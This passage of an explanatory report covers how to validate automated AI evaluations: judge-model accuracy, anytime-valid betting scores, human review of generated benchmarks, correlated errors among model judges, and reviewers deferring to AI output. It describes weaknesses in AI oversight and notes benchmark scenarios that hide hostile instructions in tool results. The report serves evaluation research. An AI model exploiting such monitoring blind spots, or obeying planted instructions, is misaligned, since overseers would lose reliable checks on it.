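The same model also judged whether the agent had behaved correctly, and its reported agreement with the expert on this was 99.4%. But that figure gives most of the weight to tests that the agent passed. The model and the expert agreed on all 30 passes in the sample but on only five of the seven fails. The expert had also seen the model's labels before reviewing the failures.

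As another check, Lin and colleagues planted faults by changing one rule at a time in copies of the airline and retail agents, then reran the tests. The tests caught all eight faults in the airline agent and four of eight in the retail agent, compared with five and two for AgentEval. AgentEval had fewer than a third as many tests, and it missed three airline faults mainly because few of its tests covered the rules involved.

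The tool bases its expected answers on the agent's own behaviour, so it can miss consistent mistakes. If an agent states a rule wrongly every time, the tool may treat the mistake as the expected answer, and the agent will pass. The tests are better suited to catching inconsistent behaviour and changes between versions. They covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries. For example, an agent that always refused to change a cabin class would pass a test that checked only the refusal.

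### Why early stopping causes false alarms

Whether the tests come from a question bank or a generator, testers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when they see something striking. Ordinary significance tests don't account for this.

Suppose a system fails exactly 5% of the time, which the tester considers acceptable. After every test, the tester calculates the probability that such a system would have failed at least this many times so far. If the probability is below 5%, the tester stops and declares the system unacceptable. This happens if there are two failures in the first seven tests, three in the first 16, four in the first 28 or five in the first 40. Each of these results has less than a 5% chance of occurring, but any one of them leads the tester to reject an acceptable system, and the chance of that within 40 tests is about 11%.

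The false-alarm rate rises with more tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who keeps checking in this way is certain to reject an acceptable system eventually.

### A betting score

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets against the system. The tester starts with a score of 1, and each result multiplies it. In this example, the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 5% on every test, whichever test the tester chooses. The tester bets that the rate is really 24%. Each multiplier is the probability of the result at a rate of 24%, divided by its probability at 5%:

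- a failure multiplies the score by 0.24/0.05 = 4.8
- a pass multiplies it by 0.76/0.95 = 0.8.

If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. So under the hypothesis, the score doesn't grow on average, no matter how the tester chooses the tests or when the tester stops. The score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise a tester who stopped there would have an average score above 1. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

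| Test | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.8 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.64 |
| 3 | Fail | 3.1 |
| 4 | Fail | 14.7 |
| 5 | Fail | 71 |

The score passes 20 at the fifth test, so the tester can stop and reject the claim that the failure rate is at most 5% on every test. The tester could have switched to a different kind of test after any of these results. But the score must include every test, even uninteresting passes, and the tester must set each test's multipliers before seeing its result.

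The drawback of this freedom is that it takes stronger evidence to set off the alarm. Two failures in seven tests would have been enough in the earlier example, but here they bring the score only to 7.5. These multipliers also work poorly if the true failure rate is only slightly above the 5% limit. If the rate is below about 12%, the score tends to shrink even though the system is breaking the limit. At a rate of 10%, even the best choice of multipliers would typically take about 145 tests to set off the alarm.

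Early passes can also leave the score too low to recover quickly. After 20 passes, it is about 0.01, and it then takes five failures in a row, instead of two, to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues developed a version that spreads the stake over many possible starting points, in case the tester needs time to find a weakness. It also adjusts the multipliers using earlier results. In their simulations, this version detected weaknesses most often.

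### What the score can and cannot show

Zhou and colleagues' formal hypothesis is that the system performs well enough on every group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of use, which was 5% in their experiments. The tester chooses a group and then draws a case from it at random. The draw must be random because a tester who found one strange prompt that always failed could otherwise repeat it and push the score past 20 after two tests, even if nobody would type that prompt in ordinary use.

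The score also treats every verdict as correct. In the study of transcript scanners, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 16% of transcripts without leaked answers. If a judge made mistakes that often in an audit, even a flawless system would appear to exceed the 5% limit, and the score would eventually reach 20.

The researchers ran a realistic trial on a system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system matched their labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The researchers set the required agreement rate at 83%. Their automated auditor was not given each case's category, but it learned from the wording and the earlier results to concentrate on the categories where the system did worst. It rejected the system more often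 than the fixed sampling plans did, except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

The same trial shows why the failure rate on tests chosen to provoke failure can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use. An auditor that had settled on the worst category would find that the system disagreed with people 42% of the time, although the overall rate was 12%. Both figures are correct, but the first applies only to that category. Reweighting the results, as in the driverless-car tests, would require probabilities that are usually unavailable when an auditor chooses tests by its own judgment. Zhou and colleagues therefore say that such samples cannot support conclusions about average performance.

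The method can also give a system a pass, though a pass means less than it may seem to. The tester first sets the number of tests within which the auditor should find a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully declare a pass before then, because the auditor might still be about to find one. From that point, a second score rises with each passed test. For example, if the tester bets on a failure rate of 1% against the limit of 5%, each passed test multiplies this score by 0.99/0.95, and the score reaches 20 after 73 passed tests in a row.

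Reaching 20 then shows that this auditor did not settle on a weakness, but a better auditor might have. In a simulation with science questions, the researchers gave a system a weakness in chemistry. An auditor that knew about the weakness could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 tests, while auditors with fixed sampling plans frequently passed the system.

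## How people check the checkers

Zhou and colleagues' betting score treats every verdict as correct, so a poor judge model can make an audit unreliable even when its statistics are sound. Most automated testing also depends on a model's verdicts or on scenarios a model wrote. People can check this work at five points, and each check catches different errors.

| What people do | Errors they can catch | Errors they will still miss |
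|---|---|---|
| Approve generated tests | Impossible situations, ambiguous instructions, wrong expected answers | Situations that the generator never produced |
| Label a sample and compare it with the judge's verdicts | Frequent mistakes by the judge | Rare mistakes, and mistakes that the people make too |
| Review flagged cases | False alarms | Problems that nothing flagged |
| Review a random sample of unflagged cases | Common misses | Rare misses |
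| Decide what the result means | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Faults in the evidence itself |

If a person reads a random 300 of 100,000 unflagged transcripts and finds no problems, then by the rule of three, up to 1,000 of the 100,000 could still contain one.

AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

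### Approving generated tests

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Guardian Agent Bench* how they checked GuardianAgentBench, a set of 580 scenarios for agents that do office work such as email, scheduling and customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each scenario in five parts: the user's goal, the user's message, the results the tools return, the correct sequence of tool calls, and the criteria for a good answer. In 182 scenarios it also made the tool results harder to handle, for instance by including an error or hiding a hostile instruction in the text.

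The checking worked as follows:

1. Scripts check the structure of each part, and Sonnet 4.5 checks whether the content makes sense. If a part fails, the model rewrites it using the feedback.
2. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro attempt the scenario.
3. At least two people independently read the scenario and the agents' attempts. They judge whether the scenario works as intended, whether the expected tool calls are the best way to do the task, and whether the criteria separate right from wrong behaviour.
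4. The team keeps the scenario only if both reviewers approve it.
5. The reviewers explain each rejection, and the team uses their explanations to improve the prompts that generate scenarios.

The team went through this cycle three times. Repairing an ambiguous calendar request fixes one test, but improving the generator's instructions can prevent many similar faults. Reading agents' attempts probably helps too, because an ambiguity is easier to notice when two capable agents have understood the same request differently.

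The team excluded tasks with several equally good solutions because the expected answers were unstable. That makes the scoring more reliable, but the benchmark doesn't test the large share of office work that has several equally good solutions.

Sonnet 4.5 also judged the agents' answers. Its verdicts matched people's in 56 of 60 cases, so the true rate of agreement is plausibly between 84% and 97%. If the model misinterpreted a task when writing it, it could easily make the same error when judging the answers. The human reviewers were the main protection against this.

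### Comparing a judge model with people

A judge model can often agree with people by chance. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people and a judge model independently assessed 60 test cases. The judge agreed with one person on 80% of them and with the other on 73%. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.44 for the first person and 0.15 for the second. These values imply that a judge giving the same number of each verdict at random would have agreed with them on about 64% and 69% of the cases.

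People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so a fair standard for a judge is how well two people agree. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper prepared in 2026 for a conference the following year, used this standard to study a career-guidance chatbot. They had 17,930 conversation turns, each a message from the chatbot or a user, and wanted to label them in 12 fields, such as whether the chatbot gave advice or praised the user. They validated their judge models in six steps:

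1. Two people labelled the same 40 turns, compared their labels and revised the definitions where they had disagreed.
2. They independently labelled 100 new messages from the chatbot and 100 from users, reading the two preceding turns for context.
3. For each field, the turns on which they agreed became the answer key. For a rating of how certain the user sounded, the key was the average of their two ratings.
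4. Before seeing any scores, the team fixed its rule. A model could label a field only if its agreement with the answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people.
5. Four models received the definitions and some worked examples, then labelled turns that were not among the examples.
6. The team froze the prompts and had the chosen models label every turn.

GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, a mid-priced model, qualified for ten of the 12 fields. It failed on the two rarest, which were whether the chatbot challenged the user and whether the user expressed an insight. Claude Sonnet 5 qualified for both. Setting the rule first was important because testing four models on 12 fields produces 48 scores, and a team that chose its threshold after seeing them could pick one that its favourite model would pass.

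The procedure is good, but the answer key leaves out every turn on which the two people disagreed, and those are probably the hardest. For praise, the kappa between the two people was 0.72, while the model's kappa against the key was 0.95. The higher figure doesn't show that the model is more consistent than a person, because the model was scored on an easier set of turns.

The standard is also low when people agree poorly. For challenges, the kappa between the two people was 0.34, so a model with only 0.29 would have qualified. Sonnet 5 scored 0.85, but the published figures imply that both people marked a challenge in only about two of the 100 chatbot messages, so the score is based on few examples. Bloom's developers also had few examples, with 40 labelled transcripts for 12 behaviours. Setting a minimum score and collecting more examples of rare behaviour would make the procedure stronger.

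The wording of the rule can also affect whether a model passes. As worded in an appendix to the study, the rule required a model to match or exceed the agreement between people, and the chosen models would have failed it on two fields.

Accurate labels can still mislead, so a person has to decide whether what they count fits the question. The chatbot had instructions not to be overly agreeable, yet in the larger of its two trials, 51.7% of its messages were labeled as containing approval or praise. The definition included brief openers such as "Great", which made up about 40% of these labels in the sample that people checked. Without those openers, Nepal and colleagues estimated the share at roughly a third.

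### Why people should label without seeing the model's answer

Human labels are a poor standard for checking a model if the people have already seen the model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions affect human labels in an experiment with 410 people. In the main part, participants marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines, some unaided and others with suggestions from GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

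GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels people made unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the people's labels. For example, the number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from four to 19. The suggestions did not save time, but they made participants more confident.

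Some of those extra labels may be right, since a suggestion can draw attention to something a reader missed. The participants were crowd workers doing a subjective task, and experts answering a clearer question might defer less. Still, agreement obtained this way doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

The same problem can arise on a small scale. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers could see the automatic labels while reviewing 90 records of agents at work, and had chosen the records partly by their flags. For 67 records, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step. The reported 100% agreement on whether the agents' answers were correct comes entirely from those 67.

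The review was still useful for finding faults. Of its 14 disagreements, 12 arose because the detector treated any repeated use of a calculator as a check of the answer. A reviewer who can see the labels may therefore find out how a detector goes wrong without learning how often it does.

### Transcripts with a known answer

Testers can also check a judge by altering a transcript so that they know what the verdict should be. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that does this. Some of its changes, such as turning a refusal into a harmful answer, should reverse the verdict. Others, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing the text, should make no difference. The tool also gives the judge several identical copies of a transcript to see whether its verdicts are stable.

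Agents' transcripts take more work to edit. One model plans edits that would make the agent break a rule, a second rewrites the messages one at a time, and a third keeps a running summary so that later edits fit the earlier ones. A person then accepts, corrects or rejects the result. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with inserted violations, mainly because the editing model's safeguards interfered. They corrected only two of the 16 transcripts that the tool edited to meet the rules.

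| Judge | Inserted violations caught | Rule-abiding transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Opus 4.5 caught 69% of the violations, but with 16 transcripts its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%. That range overlaps with the one for the other three, 64% to 97%. The best panel of three judges got 29 of the 32 transcripts right, as many as GPT-4o or Llama alone.

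The other tests covered answers to questions about dangerous misuse (FORTRESS), other potentially harmful content (HarmBench) and school essays marked from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE). The table gives the average share of correct verdicts for four judges, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Opus.

| What changed | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
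| Layout only, three versions | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Length, with added explanation | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Meaning reversed | 50% | 63% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges perform worse when the layout changes than when the wording changes. The HarmBench results fit this conclusion, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing hurt performance more. On the essays, the judges did about as badly with identical copies as with new layouts, so layout was probably not the main cause. Each test had only about ten samples, so the broader finding that no judge was reliable on every benchmark is safer than the conclusion about layout.

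The last row is more worrying. On FORTRESS, where most verdicts are yes or no, the judges were right only half the time when the change should have reversed the verdict. Some of the rewritten answers may not have reversed the meaning properly, although both a model and a person had checked them.

### When models make the same mistakes

Adding a second judge may not help if the tester, the judges and the target are similar language models, because they may all miss the same things.

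Suppose that 100 transcripts contain a real problem and that each of two judges misses 20 of them. If q is the share that each judge misses and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + φ · q(1 − q).

| | Independent misses (φ = 0) | Correlated misses (φ = 0.39) | Identical misses (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first judge | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Of those, caught by the second | 16 | 10 | 0 |
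| Missed by both | 4 | 10 | 20 |

The middle column uses a correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured in an experiment with nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth with the formula

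effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

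Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible. But the panel also had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on other tasks, including one on which it was right 93% of the time.

Using judges from different companies helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel of 21 judge configurations, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Because of this overlap, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. It still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when most of its votes are redundant.

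Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. When both models were wrong, more accurate pairs agreed more often, even if the models came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain a little of this, because good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

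These shared errors distort a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues had each judge model grade other models against its own answers instead of an answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges, working without an answer key, mark written answers from 39 models. They measured how similar each model was to the judge, using a variant of kappa that allows for both models' accuracy. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models tended to resemble the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65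 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Using a judge from another company would have avoided grading a related model, but Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

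Testers often save effort by having people review only the cases where judges disagree. In the example with correlated misses, this would find the 20 problems that exactly one judge caught but none of the ten that both missed, so people also need to read a random sample of the cases where the judges agree. Simple scripts can also help when there is a definite rule to check, because they don't have a language model's blind spots.

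### Whether reviewers defer to the AI

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of errors people make when they rely too much on automation. In errors of commission they follow wrong advice, and in errors of omission they overlook problems the tool didn't flag.

An experiment with 29 software developers shows how omissions can happen. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes how they looked for faults in short programs, either unaided or starting from a review written by ChatGPT. Those who started from the AI's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the lines it pointed to. They found a greater number of minor problems than unaided reviewers, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI was a version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably find more, but reviewers might still look mainly where it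 points.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of help work best. Participants checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, with 71.3% correct against the AI's 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

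The researchers then gave raters nine kinds of help with uncertain sentences. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Showing only search results and quotations worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly without lowering it on the others. With this help, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy.

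In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made the raters less accurate. A team that designs its review process around one such experiment should therefore repeat it as its reviewers improve.

Experts can notice some errors in a judge model's scores. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos, first alone and then with the model's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly changed some of the model's scores by at least two points out of five. The experts' agreement ratings separated these planted errors from correct scores with an AUROC of 77%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

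The experts' average error also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points when they had the judge's help. This drop probably overstates the benefit, because the calculation left out the planted errors and the person who set the correct scores had read the judge's comments. The participants had also been warned to verify the judge's scores, which reviewers may forget to do in ordinary work.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they are checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people supervising a programming agent, who felt confident while missing faults that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks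 without looking for evidence of the specific faults.

Testers can have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. They can also mix in cases with known answers, as Dong and colleagues did, to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

### Automated probes that keep the evidence

Giving people evidence they can trace is the aim of NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a 2026 project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its probes are judge models that check every citation in an agent's report against a collection of documents chosen by people. They can run while the agent is working or afterwards, and they check three things:

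- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim?
- Completeness: does the claim reflect the source's full message?
- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough evidence for the claim?

Suppose an agent writes that a software update cut braking faults by 40%. In the source, faults fell by 40% in a trial with ten cars but rose in wet weather. The claim has some support, but it leaves out the wet weather. If the claim is about a whole fleet, ten cars are also not enough evidence.

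Each probe gives a verdict with reasons, and the system stores these in an audit trail that links the agent's claims to the documents. A person can then open the source and disagree with the verdict. The probes can't detect whether the chosen documents are wrong or out of date, so the people who select the documents still have to check for this.

The probes need the same validation as any other judge model, and NIST's description gives no error rates for them. It may also be better for the audit trail to show reviewers the source before the verdict and reasons. A reviewer who sees them all together is in much the same position as the raters whom the AI misled in the experiments by Jain and colleagues.
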